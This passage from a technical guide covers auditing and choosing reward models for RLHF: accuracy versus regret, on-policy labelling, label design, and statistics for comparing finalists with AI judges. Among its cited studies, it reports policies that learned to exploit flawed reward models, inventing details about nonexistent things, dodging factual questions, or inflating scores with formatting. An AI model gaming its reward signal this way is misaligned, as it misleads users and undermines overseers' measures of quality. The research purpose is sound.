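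The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wen and colleagues optimised it against each reward model, once with PPO and no KL penalty and once with best-of-N sampling at N = 1,280. That N gives a KL divergence of about 6.2, compared with 1.8 for best-of-16. They used the 2,733 distinct prompts in RewardBench both to measure accuracy and to optimise the policy.

They estimated regret with a normalised drop ratio (NDR):

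NDR = [J(π) − J(π₀)] / [J(π*) − J(π₀)].

J is the average gold reward, π₀ is the starting policy, π is the policy optimised against the substitute, and π* is the policy optimised against the gold reward with the same settings. In the earlier example, with a gain of six points instead of ten, the NDR is 0.6. Despite the name, a higher value is better. A value of 1 means no regret, and a negative value means optimisation made the policy worse.

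The Spearman rank correlation between accuracy and NDR was 0.753 for best-of-N and 0.610 for PPO. Wen and colleagues also checked how well the policy from the most accurate substitute ranked, scoring each case 1 if it came first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on. The average score was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for picking one of nine at random. Accuracy was clearly useful, but reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different regrets.

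Wen and colleagues attribute the stronger correlation for best-of-N to the fact that it changes the policy less and more stably. Their tests of KL penalties partly fit this explanation. A moderate penalty raised the rank correlation under PPO from 0.48 to 0.67, but it also made the most accurate reward model less likely to produce the best policy.

Accuracy predicted regret much less well when the reward models differed in the amount of training data than when they differed in size, possibly because the reward models in the data experiment had such similar accuracy. With public reward models and best-of-32 sampling, higher RewardBench scores correlated with higher scores on MT-Bench, a chat test, but with a good deal of scatter.

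### What independent noise would predict

To explain the link between accuracy and regret, Wen and colleagues start from regressional Goodhart, the simplest form of the principle that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it. Here the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise:

r = r* + z.

A high score then comes partly from a good response and partly from lucky noise. Suppose that r* and z follow bell curves centred on zero, with variances σ_r² and σ². A response with a score of c then has an expected true reward of dc, where

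d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²).

The noise also determines the accuracy. Wen and colleagues solved the relation numerically, but it has a simple closed form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

If a reward model is 75% accurate, d is 0.5, so half of the apparent gain is real. At 90% accuracy, d is 0.90.

Under these assumptions, two reward models with the same accuracy would always have the same d, and the true reward would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. The best-of-N results contradicted both predictions. With the clean-label reward model as gold, the gold reward hardly fell as optimisation went on. With a gold model trained with 15% of its labels flipped, it fell noticeably for almost every substitute, including those with accuracies similar to the ones in the first case. Independent noise can't cause such a fall. The errors probably depended on the type of response, so stronger optimisation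 favoured the types that the reward model scored too highly. Accuracy is an average over the test pairs, so it can miss errors of this kind.

### Test responses from the policy's own model

If errors depend on the type of response, testing on the policy's own responses should help. Wen and colleagues checked this with their single-model test sets, which all used the RewardBench prompts. The table gives the rank correlation between accuracy and NDR for each set.

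| Source of the test responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench mix | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

This result is a problem for on-policy audits. The policy's own responses were the worst of the five sources for best-of-N. They were the best for PPO, but their lead over the original mix was only 0.038, less than the paper's margin of 0.047 for redrawing the responses. They were also slightly worse than Qwen2's responses at identifying the reward model that would produce the best PPO policy. New training runs could change these figures even more. For PPO without a KL penalty, the rank correlation is 0.61 in the main experiment and 0.48 in the penalty tests.

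The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. Wen and colleagues sampled many responses to each prompt, ranked them by gold reward, and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. For best-of-N, accuracy was most predictive when the better response came from the middle of the ranking and the worse one from the bottom. For PPO, the best pairs combined a top response with a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO pushing the policy harder towards high-reward outputs, so that the reward model has to tell good responses from very good ones. Sampling from the policy does not by itself produce the right mix of these pairs.

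Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. But ranking five responses takes more comparisons. When the researchers fixed the number of comparisons and made the labels noisy, extra responses still helped best-of-N, with diminishing returns, but made no significant difference for PPO.

The design of the experiment may explain why using the policy's own responses made so little difference. Flipping labels at random makes a reward model worse on every kind of response, so the one with the fewest flipped labels is likely to score highest whichever language model wrote the test responses. A mismatch between the test responses and the policy's responses can change the ranking only if the reward models are good at judging different kinds of response. Razin and colleagues' five reward models did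 differ in this way. The one trained without pairs from the policy was the most accurate on UltraFeedback's responses and the least accurate on the policy's outputs. A team choosing among reward models from several developers is probably in a situation more like this, because each developer trains on different responses.

### Changing the prompts

Wen and colleagues also tested prompt mismatch. They had GPT-4o reword a growing share of the RewardBench prompts, or replace them with new prompts of the same category, and measured accuracy on the resulting set. They still optimised the policy on the original prompts. As the share of reworded prompts grew, accuracy predicted regret under PPO steadily less well. Rewording had less effect for best-of-N.

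The results were less consistent when the prompts were split by category. For best-of-N, regret on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics and at most 0.34 with accuracy on any other category. Under PPO, the correlation with mathematics accuracy fell to 0.15, below the 0.31 for accuracy on safety prompts. The researchers suggest that different types of prompt affect one another during PPO because every update changes the whole policy. For reinforcement learning, a team would do better to test on prompts that match the full training mix than to test only the category it cares about most.

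### Errors that help training

In a study of which ranking errors matter, Shang and colleagues compared reward models' accuracy on a policy's training prompts with their accuracy on RewardBench 2. They prove that some ranking errors do no harm in policy-gradient training and that others speed it up.

In the paper's simplified setting, training pushes the probability of a response y up or down with a force of π(y)[r(y) − V], where π(y) is the response's probability and V is the policy's average reward. Suppose that 5% of the time the policy writes an excellent response with a reward of 1, 50% of the time a mediocre one with a reward of 0.8, and 45% of the time bad ones with a reward of −1. V is then 0. The force is 0.05 for the excellent response and 0.40 for the mediocre one, so the policy soon writes the mediocre response almost every time. Its reward variance is then close to zero, and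 training stalls.

Now suppose a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1. V falls to −0.9, the push on the excellent response rises to 0.095, and the push on the mediocre one becomes −0.05. The policy moves directly toward the excellent response. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. The result requires the responses to be unrelated. If the mediocre and excellent responses resemble each other, learning one can help the policy learn the other.

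Some reward model errors have little or no effect on training. If a bad response gets the wrong score but still scores below the policy's average, training still makes that response less likely. An error on a response that the policy almost never writes also has little effect. Because the effect of an error depends on the policy, Shang and colleagues propose a policy-dependent "harm-aware" accuracy. It doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if every worse response scores below the reward model's average score for the policy's outputs on that prompt. Estimating the average took ten sampled outputs per prompt and no extra labels.

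### Thirteen reward models on two sets of prompts

Shang and colleagues used RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts for their 156 training runs. The 13 reward models were public ones with RewardBench 2 scores from about 31 to 84, and they again used ArmoRM as the true reward. They measured accuracy on 500 of the training prompts and on RewardBench 2 without its Ties domain. They relabelled the pairs in both tests with ArmoRM so that the standard of quality was the same.

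The paper's tables give these rank correlations between accuracy and the increase in true reward:

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Harm-aware accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.41 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

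For every policy, accuracy on the training prompts was a better guide than RewardBench 2 accuracy, but still a poor one. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.56 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, and only the −0.89 does. Choosing the reward model that was most accurate on the training prompts would have lost 26%, 18%, 16% and 3% of the best possible gain for the four policies, in the order of the table. Choosing by RewardBench 2 accuracy would have lost 28%, 24%, 25% and 6%. A random choice would have lost 25% on average for the larger Llama policy and 14% for OLMo, so choosing by accuracy on the training prompts did no better than chance for these two.

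A reward model's quality can depend heavily on the policy. The small reward model internlm2-1.8b-reward was the best of the 13 for OLMo and the worst for the other three policies. Training with it left the true reward of the smaller Llama policy and of Qwen3 far below their starting levels. Its accuracy on the training prompts was 83%, the sixth highest, so that accuracy did not predict the drop. It came second to last on RewardBench 2, so a benchmark screen would have removed it. The same screen would have removed RM-Gemma-2B, which came last on RewardBench 2 but was second best for both OLMo and the larger Llama policy.

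The choice of true reward had a larger effect than the choice of prompts. When Shang and colleagues replaced ArmoRM with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model as the true reward and repeated the experiment on the smaller Llama policy, the correlation for accuracy on the training prompts rose from −0.11 to 0.76. Part of this increase comes from five candidates that took the top five places and belong to the same Skywork family as the new true reward. Among the other eight candidates, the correlation is about 0.5. A team that relies on a public benchmark accepts its labels along with its prompts, and those labels may not reflect what the team wants from its policy.

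### Separating prompts from responses

At first sight, Shang and colleagues seem to support testing on the policy's own outputs, and Wen and colleagues seem to oppose it. But the accuracy that Shang and colleagues measured on the training prompts used UltraFeedback's responses, which came from other models. Their experiment says nothing direct about the value of the policy's own outputs, so the two studies don't conflict. The table sets out what changed in each comparison, using rank correlations under PPO or RLOO:

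| Comparison | What changed | Effect on the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues: RewardBench's responses to the policy's own | Responses | 0.61 to 0.65 |
| Razin and colleagues: UltraFeedback's responses to the policy's own | Responses | −0.3 to 0.6, with five reward models |
| Wen and colleagues: original prompts to reworded ones | Prompts | Steady fall |
| Shang and colleagues: training prompts to RewardBench 2 | Prompts, responses and format | 0.04 to −0.34, averaged over four policies |

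Both studies that changed the prompts found that accuracy on unfamiliar prompts predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. Wen and colleagues ran the cleaner test. Shang and colleagues found a large drop, but some of it may have come from other changes they made by moving to RewardBench 2, which uses responses from a different pool of models and replaces pairs with a choice of one response from four.

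The evidence on responses is more divided, plausibly because the two sets of reward models differ. Shang and colleagues weighted each test pair by how likely the policy was to write the two responses, which moves the test towards the policy's own outputs without new labels. The weighting didn't consistently help, even though their 13 reward models came from several developers. But weighting is only a rough substitute for fresh outputs, because it can't add the kinds of response that UltraFeedback lacks.

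### A benchmark on the team's own prompts

If prompts account for most of the benefit, a team can get much of it without a recurring audit. It could collect responses from several language models to a few hundred prompts from its training set, and have a judge it trusts label them once. The team could then test every later candidate reward model on the same labelled responses, which would stay useful after the policy changed as long as the prompts stayed similar. This would remove prompt mismatch and reliance on someone else's labels.

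A fixed benchmark may be enough for best-of-N sampling. In that setting, accuracy predicted regret fairly well, and the policy's own responses were the least useful of the five response sources that Wen and colleagues tried.

An audit is more useful when the reward model will be used for reinforcement learning, especially if the shortlisted models were trained on different kinds of response. Razin and colleagues' five reward models are the clearest example, because a one-time benchmark of UltraFeedback responses on the training prompts would have ranked first the model that was worst for training the policy. Even perfectly matching the prompts and responses to those in training wouldn't guarantee a good choice, because accuracy doesn't measure reward variance and may miss the lineage effect that Malik and colleagues found in PPO. The policy's outputs also change during training, so a match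 at the start may not last.

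## Which outputs an audit should label

An audit can label random samples from the policy before training, the best of sixteen responses to a prompt, or samples from the policy after a few hundred training steps. These kinds of output differ from one another. Random samples from the starting policy are the easiest to obtain, but samples from a trained policy are the closest to what the reward model will score during training.

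### Random samples from the starting policy

The team draws a few hundred prompts from its training set and samples two responses to each from the policy, using the sampling settings planned for training. Labellers pick the better response in every pair. Each finalist reward model then scores the same pairs, and the team calculates how often it scores the labellers' choice higher.

Labelling the policy's own responses reveals reward models that do well on a benchmark's responses but poorly on the policy's, like the one Razin and colleagues trained without any of the policy's responses. It can also reveal a specific flaw if the prompts bring it out. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train small policies against two reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs. The researchers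 then asked the trained policies about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that don't exist. The policies trained with the Qwen-based reward model invented details in 97% to 100% of their answers. Those trained with the Llama-based one did so in only 17% and 30%, but they left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered.

Labelling samples from the starting policies could have revealed that the Qwen-based reward model favoured invented details. On questions that have no answer, those policies already invented details in 83% and 95% of their responses, and the reward model scored the inventions 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above honest admissions of uncertainty. But the training prompts rarely included such questions, so an audit of randomly drawn prompts would probably have missed the problem. A team can reduce this risk by adding a few dozen unanswerable questions to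 the audit.

The Llama-based reward model's flaw would have been harder to detect. On samples from the starting Qwen policy, it gave invented and honest answers the same average score. It scored evasive answers higher only after training had changed the policy's responses.

### Each finalist's best-of-N picks

For this source, the policy generates more responses, say 16 per prompt, and every finalist reward model scores all of them. Labellers compare each finalist's top-scoring response with a random one from the same 16. The best finalist is the one whose top-scoring responses win most often.

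The labels then fall mostly on high-scoring responses, where errors do the most damage. A derivation in *Chasing the Tail* shows how much more these responses matter. Suppose that training with a KL penalty of strength β reaches its optimum and that the reward model's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If q(u) is the average true quality of responses with score u, *Chasing the Tail* gives the trained policy's average quality as

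∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)].

With β = 0.1, the top tenth of scores carries 63% of the weight and the bottom half carries 0.7%. This is mild optimisation, with about the same KL divergence as best-of-9 sampling. Both responses in a random pair fall in the top tenth only 1% of the time, while a best-of-16 pick falls there 81% of the time.

Even so, an audit of best-of-N picks can miss a failure that appears only in reinforcement learning. The three Llama-based reward models that Malik and colleagues tested chose well among the starting policy's responses but trained it badly, so an audit of their picks would have favoured them. Auditing random pairs from the same policy would probably have been no better. Auditing the picks would, however, have given some warning about the two reward models with mismatched prompts, which did worse in best-of-16 sampling than eight of the nine sound,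 matched ones.

This evidence is limited because the best-of-16 test and PPO used different prompts. An audit on the PPO prompts might still have caught the Llama-based models.

Wang and colleagues largely avoided this problem by taking the prompts for both methods from UltraFeedback. They used the average of two larger reward models as the measure of true quality, and studied what widened the gap between the score and that measure. To isolate the effect of formatting, they removed it from the responses and scored them again. Formatting accounted for 35% of the increase in the gap after 600 steps of training a Qwen policy with the Qwen-based reward model. It accounted for none of the increase in best-of-N sampling from the same starting policy, with N as high as 256. Training can make an occasional habit constant, whereas best-of-N can only select from what the policy already writes.

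### Samples from a briefly trained policy

To find such failures, the team trains a copy of the policy against each finalist for a limited number of steps. Labellers then compare each copy's responses with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar comparison on 100 science questions. The trained policy's response won on 72 of them and the untrained policy's on 6, with 13 ties and 9 verdicts of "unsure".

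The comparison can mislead if training is too short. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the formatting problem had not yet appeared at step 100, and removing the formatting at that point would have widened the gap between score and quality. The problem was more worrying in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, which trained policies with several edited versions of a reward model and ranked six of them by the same kind of gap. The ranking at step 25 was largely the reverse of the ranking at step 200, with a rank correlation of −0.77.

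The early differences in true quality were also far too small for a few hundred human labels to detect. Over steps 20 to 30, the best and worst versions differed by about 0.04 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 by the end. With three other reward models, trained on more data, the order at steps 20 to 30 was still correct at step 200. A team can't know in advance whether the early order will last, so a trial run should continue until the policies have clearly diverged, which took more than 100 steps in these small experiments.

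A 200-step run took about 14 GPU-hours for a policy with 1.7 billion parameters. Larger runs take much more compute. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), a typical PPO run used 32 GPUs for about 48 hours, or roughly 1,500 GPU-hours. Three finalists' trial runs, each a tenth as long, would take about 460 GPU-hours in total, although the team could continue the winner's run instead of starting again.

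### Labels that serve every finalist

Suppose a team wants 200 comparisons for each of three finalists:

| Source of responses | Comparisons to label | Extra comparisons for a fourth finalist | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, random samples | 200 | 0 | Generating 400 responses |
| Starting policy, best-of-16 picks | 600 | 200 | Generating 3,200 responses |
| Briefly trained policies | 600 | 200 | A training run for each finalist |

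Labels on random samples record which of two responses is better, regardless of how any reward model scores them. The team can therefore reuse them for every finalist, including one added a month later, and needs new ones only when the policy changes. Best-of-N picks and the outputs of a briefly trained policy depend on which finalist was used for the selection or training, so both need new labels for each finalist. Some finalists will pick the same responses, which saves a few labels.

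Automatic checking removes this difference for best-of-N picks. If a program can check the answers, as it can for many mathematics and coding problems, the team can grade all 3,200 responses once and look up the result for any finalist's pick. Grading them all by hand would take as many labels as comparing the picks of sixteen finalists.

### Checks that need no labels

Before labelling anything, the team can look up each finalist's base model and training prompts, since Malik and colleagues found worse PPO results when either differed from the policy's. A mismatch is a warning but doesn't prove that a reward model will fail. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama policies with reward models from both families and measured the share of the score gain that came without a matching gain in true quality. For the Qwen policy, the share was 41% with the Qwen-based reward model and 43% with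 the Llama-based one. For the Llama policy, it was 61% with the Qwen-based reward model and 66% with the Llama-based one, so the reward model from the policy's own family had no advantage.

The two studies tested different kinds of mismatch. Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models shared the policy's pretraining but differed in later training. Wang and colleagues varied the pretraining and trained all the reward models on the same preference data, generated in equal parts by three model families. A finalist whose lineage differs from the policy's is therefore a good candidate for a trial run, where a mismatch that matters should show up.

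Wang and colleagues found that reward models scored responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations too high. This bias can distort a benchmark that mixes responses from several families. In an audit, both responses in a pair come from the same policy or a trained copy of it, so a constant bias cancels out when their scores are compared.

The amount of preference data mattered more than model family. With best-of-64 sampling, the share of the score gain not matched by a gain in quality fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 preference pairs to 17% for those trained on 80,000. Developers often publish the number of training pairs, so it is easy to check.

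The next check is how much rewards vary across responses to the same prompt, since low variance is a sign of slow training. About 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts should be enough to estimate this variance. The check matters less for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Because of this division, multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant has no effect on training.

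### Forecasting changes in behaviour

The same samples can show how a policy's behaviour is likely to change under one finalist compared with another. The recipe in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* has four main steps:

1. Sample about 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts from the current policy.
2. Score them with both reward models, using the standardisation planned for training.
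3. Count a behaviour of interest in each response, such as bullet points, words or refusals.
4. For each prompt, calculate the covariance between the behaviour and the difference in scores, and average it over the prompts.

Suppose that a policy writes four responses to a prompt:

| Bullet points | Score from B minus score from A |
|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0.3 |

The covariance is positive (0.5), so training with B should produce more bullet points than training with A, because each update makes high-scoring responses more probable. A small update of size η changes the average of a behaviour f by about η Cov(f, r), so using B instead of A changes the result by about η Cov(f, r_B − r_A). Under GRPO, the team first divides each reward model's scores by their standard deviation within the prompt.

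The researchers tested the recipe on eight versions of a reward model, which differed in how strongly they favoured headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources. They fixed their forecasts before training any policies with these versions. Two versions made the responses so long that a rule set in advance excluded them from the main analysis. For the other six, the forecasts predicted the same direction from all six starting policies for 20 of the 24 possible changes in behaviour, and all 20 were right at the end of training. With one coefficient fitted for each of headers, list markers and length, the forecasts also explained 82% of the changes in those features. A simpler method, based on how far the score falls when a feature is deleted, explained 50% and did especially badly on length.

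Choosing between finalists is more like the paper's test of the three reward models trained on more data. In that test, forecasts using coefficients from the earlier runs got all seven consistent directions right and explained 66% of the changes. They were less reliable about amounts. With the one replacement reward model built on Llama instead of Qwen, the policy added about three times as many headers as forecast.

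Forecasting quality still requires a human or model judge, and the researchers used two strong reward models. The calculation is the same, with quality in place of the behaviour. For the six edited versions, the forecast ranking of true quality had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the actual ranking over steps 20 to 30, but by step 200 the order had reversed. For the three replacements, the forecast order was right at both points. For 13 fixes from earlier experiments whose results the researchers already knew, the correlation between the forecasts and the change in true quality was only 0.28 to 0.51.

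A team with labelled pairs from the starting policy could make a rough version of this forecast. For each pair, it would subtract A's margin in favour of the better response from B's, then average the differences across pairs. A positive average would favour B. Unlike accuracy, this average takes the size of the margins into account, but the paper didn't test it with human labels.

All these results come from one setup with 1.7-billion-parameter policies, and the main tests started from policies already trained for 600 steps. The forecasts are most useful for deciding what to look for. If one finalist is likely to double response length, the team can ask labellers whether longer responses are better.

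### Choosing the labellers

A program is the cheapest way to label outputs whose answers it can check, but someone should check a sample of its labels by hand. Malik and colleagues found that differences in rounding, units and wording made mathematics answers hard to match automatically, and that even a language model comparing them with a reference answer made mistakes.

Programs can't judge most open-ended responses, and for these the choice between experts and crowd workers can affect an audit's result. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the two groups on existing preference data. Their labels often differed on individual items, but both sets of labels produced the same ranking of language models. These disagreements matter more in an audit, which checks each reward model against the individual labels. Three AI judges in the study also agreed with the crowd workers more than with the experts,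 by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. A reward model trained on AI judgements may therefore score higher when crowd workers label the audit than when experts do.

Experts are the safer choice when a good answer is hard to tell from a convincing one. A reward model that favours confidently stated falsehoods will seem accurate to a labeller who doesn't check facts. But checking takes time. The professional annotators in *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, could use any tools to check facts and completed about 40 three-way comparisons a day. At that rate, two labels on each of 200 comparisons would take 80 hours. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) paid its experts $250 an hour, so the total would be $20,000. Simple pairs should be quicker, and many tasks don't need experts at that price.

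### Instructions and blinding

Comparisons usually produce more consistent labels than ratings do. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of image quality, at least four of five annotators agreed on 65.6% of pairs when they compared the images directly, and on 52.7% when their preferences were derived from separate ratings of the same images. The result may not hold for text, but it fits Ziegler and colleagues' experience with ratings.

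The instructions should explain what "better" means for this policy and cover cases where labellers are likely to disagree, such as a choice between a correct but curt answer and a friendly one with a small error. A trial on twenty or thirty pairs will usually turn up more of these cases, and the team should revise the instructions before the real labelling starts. *Multimodal RewardBench* needed several pilot rounds to get its experts to agree well enough.

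Labellers should not know which policy wrote a response or which finalist picked it, and the order of the two responses should be random. The human comparison in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* followed both rules. The annotator could also answer "tie" or "unsure", which avoids recording a guess as a preference. If the audit uses best-of-N picks, mixing all the finalists' picks in one batch prevents a labeller's mood or fatigue from affecting one finalist more than another.

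Two people should label at least some of the pairs so that the team can see how often they disagree. *EditScore* (2025), which covers image editing, found that labels were less noisy when two experts discussed each item. But if the two discuss every item before labelling it, the team can't measure how often they would have disagreed. The annotators in *Cheems* labelled independently first and then discussed their differences, which gives both an agreement rate and a settled label.

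A short written reason for each choice is also useful. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-use tasks, three annotators judged each item and wrote down their reasoning, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The labelling and review took about 800 hours, far too long for a small audit, but writing one sentence per pair adds little work. If a finalist's choices differ from the labels, the reasons can show whether it repeatedly misses factual errors or only favours a different style.

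The team should keep the same instructions and labellers from one audit to the next. Otherwise, if a reward model's accuracy falls after the policy changes, the team won't know whether the new policy or a change in the labelling caused the drop.

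## Estimating differences between finalists from few labels

A reward model that ranks 150 of 200 labelled pairs correctly has a measured accuracy of 75%. Another 200 pairs would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error describes how far such figures typically fall from the true accuracy. For an accuracy p measured on n pairs, it is

√[p(1 − p) / n].

An accuracy of 75% measured on 200 labelled pairs has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 69% to 81%. Finalists that have passed the same benchmark screen may well differ by less than that. If the team tested a second finalist on 200 different pairs, the standard error of the difference between the two accuracies would be about 4.3 points.

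### Labelling only discordant pairs

Testing both finalists on the same pairs gives a more precise estimate of their difference, because some pairs are easy for both reward models and others are hard for both. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured this effect in machine translation. Giving two translation systems separate inputs raised the variance of the estimated difference by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset. The number of labels a comparison needs is proportional to this variance, which is the square of the standard error.

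Sharing the pairs also makes most of the labels unnecessary. For each pair, let d be 1 if only finalist A ranks it correctly, −1 if only finalist B does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of d over all the pairs is A's accuracy minus B's. If A and B rank a pair in the same order, d is 0 whichever response is better, so the team can leave the pair unlabelled. If they rank it in opposite orders, the pair is called discordant. Exactly one finalist is right, and the team needs a label to find out which.

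Let D be the share of pairs that are discordant, and w the share of discordant pairs on which A is right. The difference in accuracy is then

Δ = D(2w − 1),

and its standard error from n scored pairs is √[(D − Δ²)/n].

Suppose that A and B disagree on 20% of pairs and that A is 5 points more accurate, which makes w 62.5%. If a team labels 200 random pairs, about 160 of the labels go to pairs that can't separate the finalists, and the difference has a standard error of 3.1 points. If the team instead uses more computing time to score 1,000 pairs and labels only the 200 or so on which A and B disagree, the standard error falls to 1.4 points.

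Researchers often plan a comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. This takes about

n = 7.85 (D − Δ²) / Δ²

scored pairs. In the example, n is about 620, of which 124 need labels. With a separate random sample for each finalist, the same test would take about 1,200 labelled pairs per finalist.

The table gives the number of labels for other cases, with the number of scored pairs in brackets.

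| True difference | 10% of pairs discordant | 20% discordant | 40% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 31 (310) | 124 (620) | 500 (1,250) |
| 3 points | 86 (860) | 350 (1,740) | 1,390 (3,480) |
| 2 points | 195 (1,950) | 780 (3,920) | 3,140 (7,840) |

Comparing two finalists takes far fewer labels when they usually agree. Halving their discordance, the share of pairs on which they disagree, cuts the labels needed to about a quarter. The team can measure discordance before paying for any labels. Discordance also caps the difference in accuracy, so two finalists that disagree on 2% of pairs can't differ by more than 2 points.

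Suppose the team labels 124 discordant pairs out of 620 and A is right on 78 of them. A's lead is (78 − 46)/620, or 5.2 points, with a standard error of 1.8 points. If the finalists were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.5% of the time.

A team that only wants to pick the better finalist needs less evidence. With the same 5-point difference, it would pick the right finalist from 50 discordant labels about 96% of the time. All these figures are for a single comparison whose size the team fixes in advance, and they change if the team stops early or compares several finalists.

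### Pairs on which the finalists agree

Labelling only discordant pairs leaves each finalist's accuracy unknown. In the example, A is right on 78 discordant pairs out of 620 pairs in total. Its accuracy could be anywhere from 12.6%, if both finalists are wrong on all the unlabelled pairs, to 92.6%, if both are right on all of them. The team would know which finalist is better but not whether either is good enough to use, and it would miss any flaw that the two share.

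Labelling a small random sample of the agreed pairs narrows this range. If labellers check 50 pairs and find that the finalists ranked 39 correctly, A's accuracy is about 75% and B's about 70%, each with a standard error of nearly 5 points. These estimates are imprecise, but they would show if both finalists were little better than chance.

The labels are also less useful for comparing other finalists. Suppose the team adds a third finalist, C, and any two of the three disagree on 20% of pairs. All three then agree on 70% of pairs, so the team needs labels for the other 30%, or 186 of the 620. It already has 124 of these labels and needs 62 more, for the pairs on which C disagrees with both A and B, so it should keep the unlabelled responses.

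### Adding an AI judge

An AI judge, a language model instructed to pick the better response, can label thousands of pairs cheaply, but replacing people with it altogether is risky. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that doing so can even reverse a ranking. Suppose two finalists are right wherever the judge is right, and also on some pairs where it is wrong. The better finalist then disagrees with the judge more often, so ranking the finalists by agreement with the judge puts them in the wrong order. In a less extreme test, Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to judge ten leading models' answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly, but ranking the models by its verdicts put them badly out of order.

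Correcting for a judge's known biases can also make its results worse. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that adjusting for a preference for long answers helped on a test where length was unrelated to quality. But on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers per prompt, longer answers tended to rank higher, and the share of top-two answers recovered fell from 58% to 52% after the adjustment.

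Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to measure the judge's bias instead of assuming what it is. For two finalists, the procedure is as follows:

1. Collect a large pool of discordant pairs.
2. Have people label a random sample of n of them.
3. Have the AI judge label the same n pairs and the other N.
4. Use the n shared pairs to correct the judge's average on the rest.

Let h be the share of the n pairs on which people side with A, meaning that they prefer the response A scored higher. Let g₁ be the share of the same pairs on which the judge sides with A, and g₂ its share on the other N pairs. The estimate of w is

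ŵ = h + λ(g₂ − g₁).

The judge's verdicts reveal whether the human-labelled sample happens to favour A more than the rest of the pool does, and the formula adjusts for it. The weight λ sets how much the judge counts. At λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. At λ = 1, it is the judge's average on the other pairs plus the gap between people and judge on the shared ones. The most precise estimate comes from

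λ = Cov(h, g) / [(1 + n/N) Var(g)],

where the covariance and variance are those of the individual verdicts.

Suppose the pool has 1,100 discordant pairs and people label 100 of them, with these results:

| | People side with A | People side with B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sides with A | 52 | 6 | 58 |
| Judge sides with B | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

On the other 1,000 pairs, the judge picks A 54% of the time. The covariance is 0.52 − 0.64 × 0.58 = 0.149 and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.58 × 0.42 = 0.244, so λ is about 0.56. The estimate is 0.64 + 0.56 × (0.54 − 0.58), or 61.8%.

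Its standard error is 3.8 points, compared with 4.8 for the human labels alone, which makes the 100 labels as informative as 156. Setting λ to 1 would have given a standard error of 4.5 points and lost most of the benefit. If 20% of all pairs are discordant, A's lead in accuracy is 4.7 points with a standard error of 1.5. The human labels alone would have given an estimate of 5.6 points with a standard error of 1.9.

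For any fixed λ, the estimate is unbiased no matter how biased the judge is, as long as people label a random sample from the same pool. Martinon, Merad and Raki (2026) write in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* that a worse judge widens the confidence intervals but doesn't make them invalid. They recommend the usual intervals based on the normal distribution only when there are at least 50 human labels, and bootstrap methods, which resample the data, for smaller samples.

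*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates into the estimate. In the example, the judge picks A on 81% of the pairs where people pick A and on 17% of the pairs where they don't. The method can allow for rates that vary between types of response.

### The benchmark score as a prior

A finalist's existing benchmark score can't replace the judge's verdicts in the PPI formula. PPI needs a proxy verdict on each pair, and it gains precision from the correlation between those verdicts and the human labels. A reward model's benchmark score is the same for every pair, so the two averages, g₁ and g₂, would cancel, leaving only the human estimate. The benchmark's individual labels don't help either, because they apply to other models' responses.

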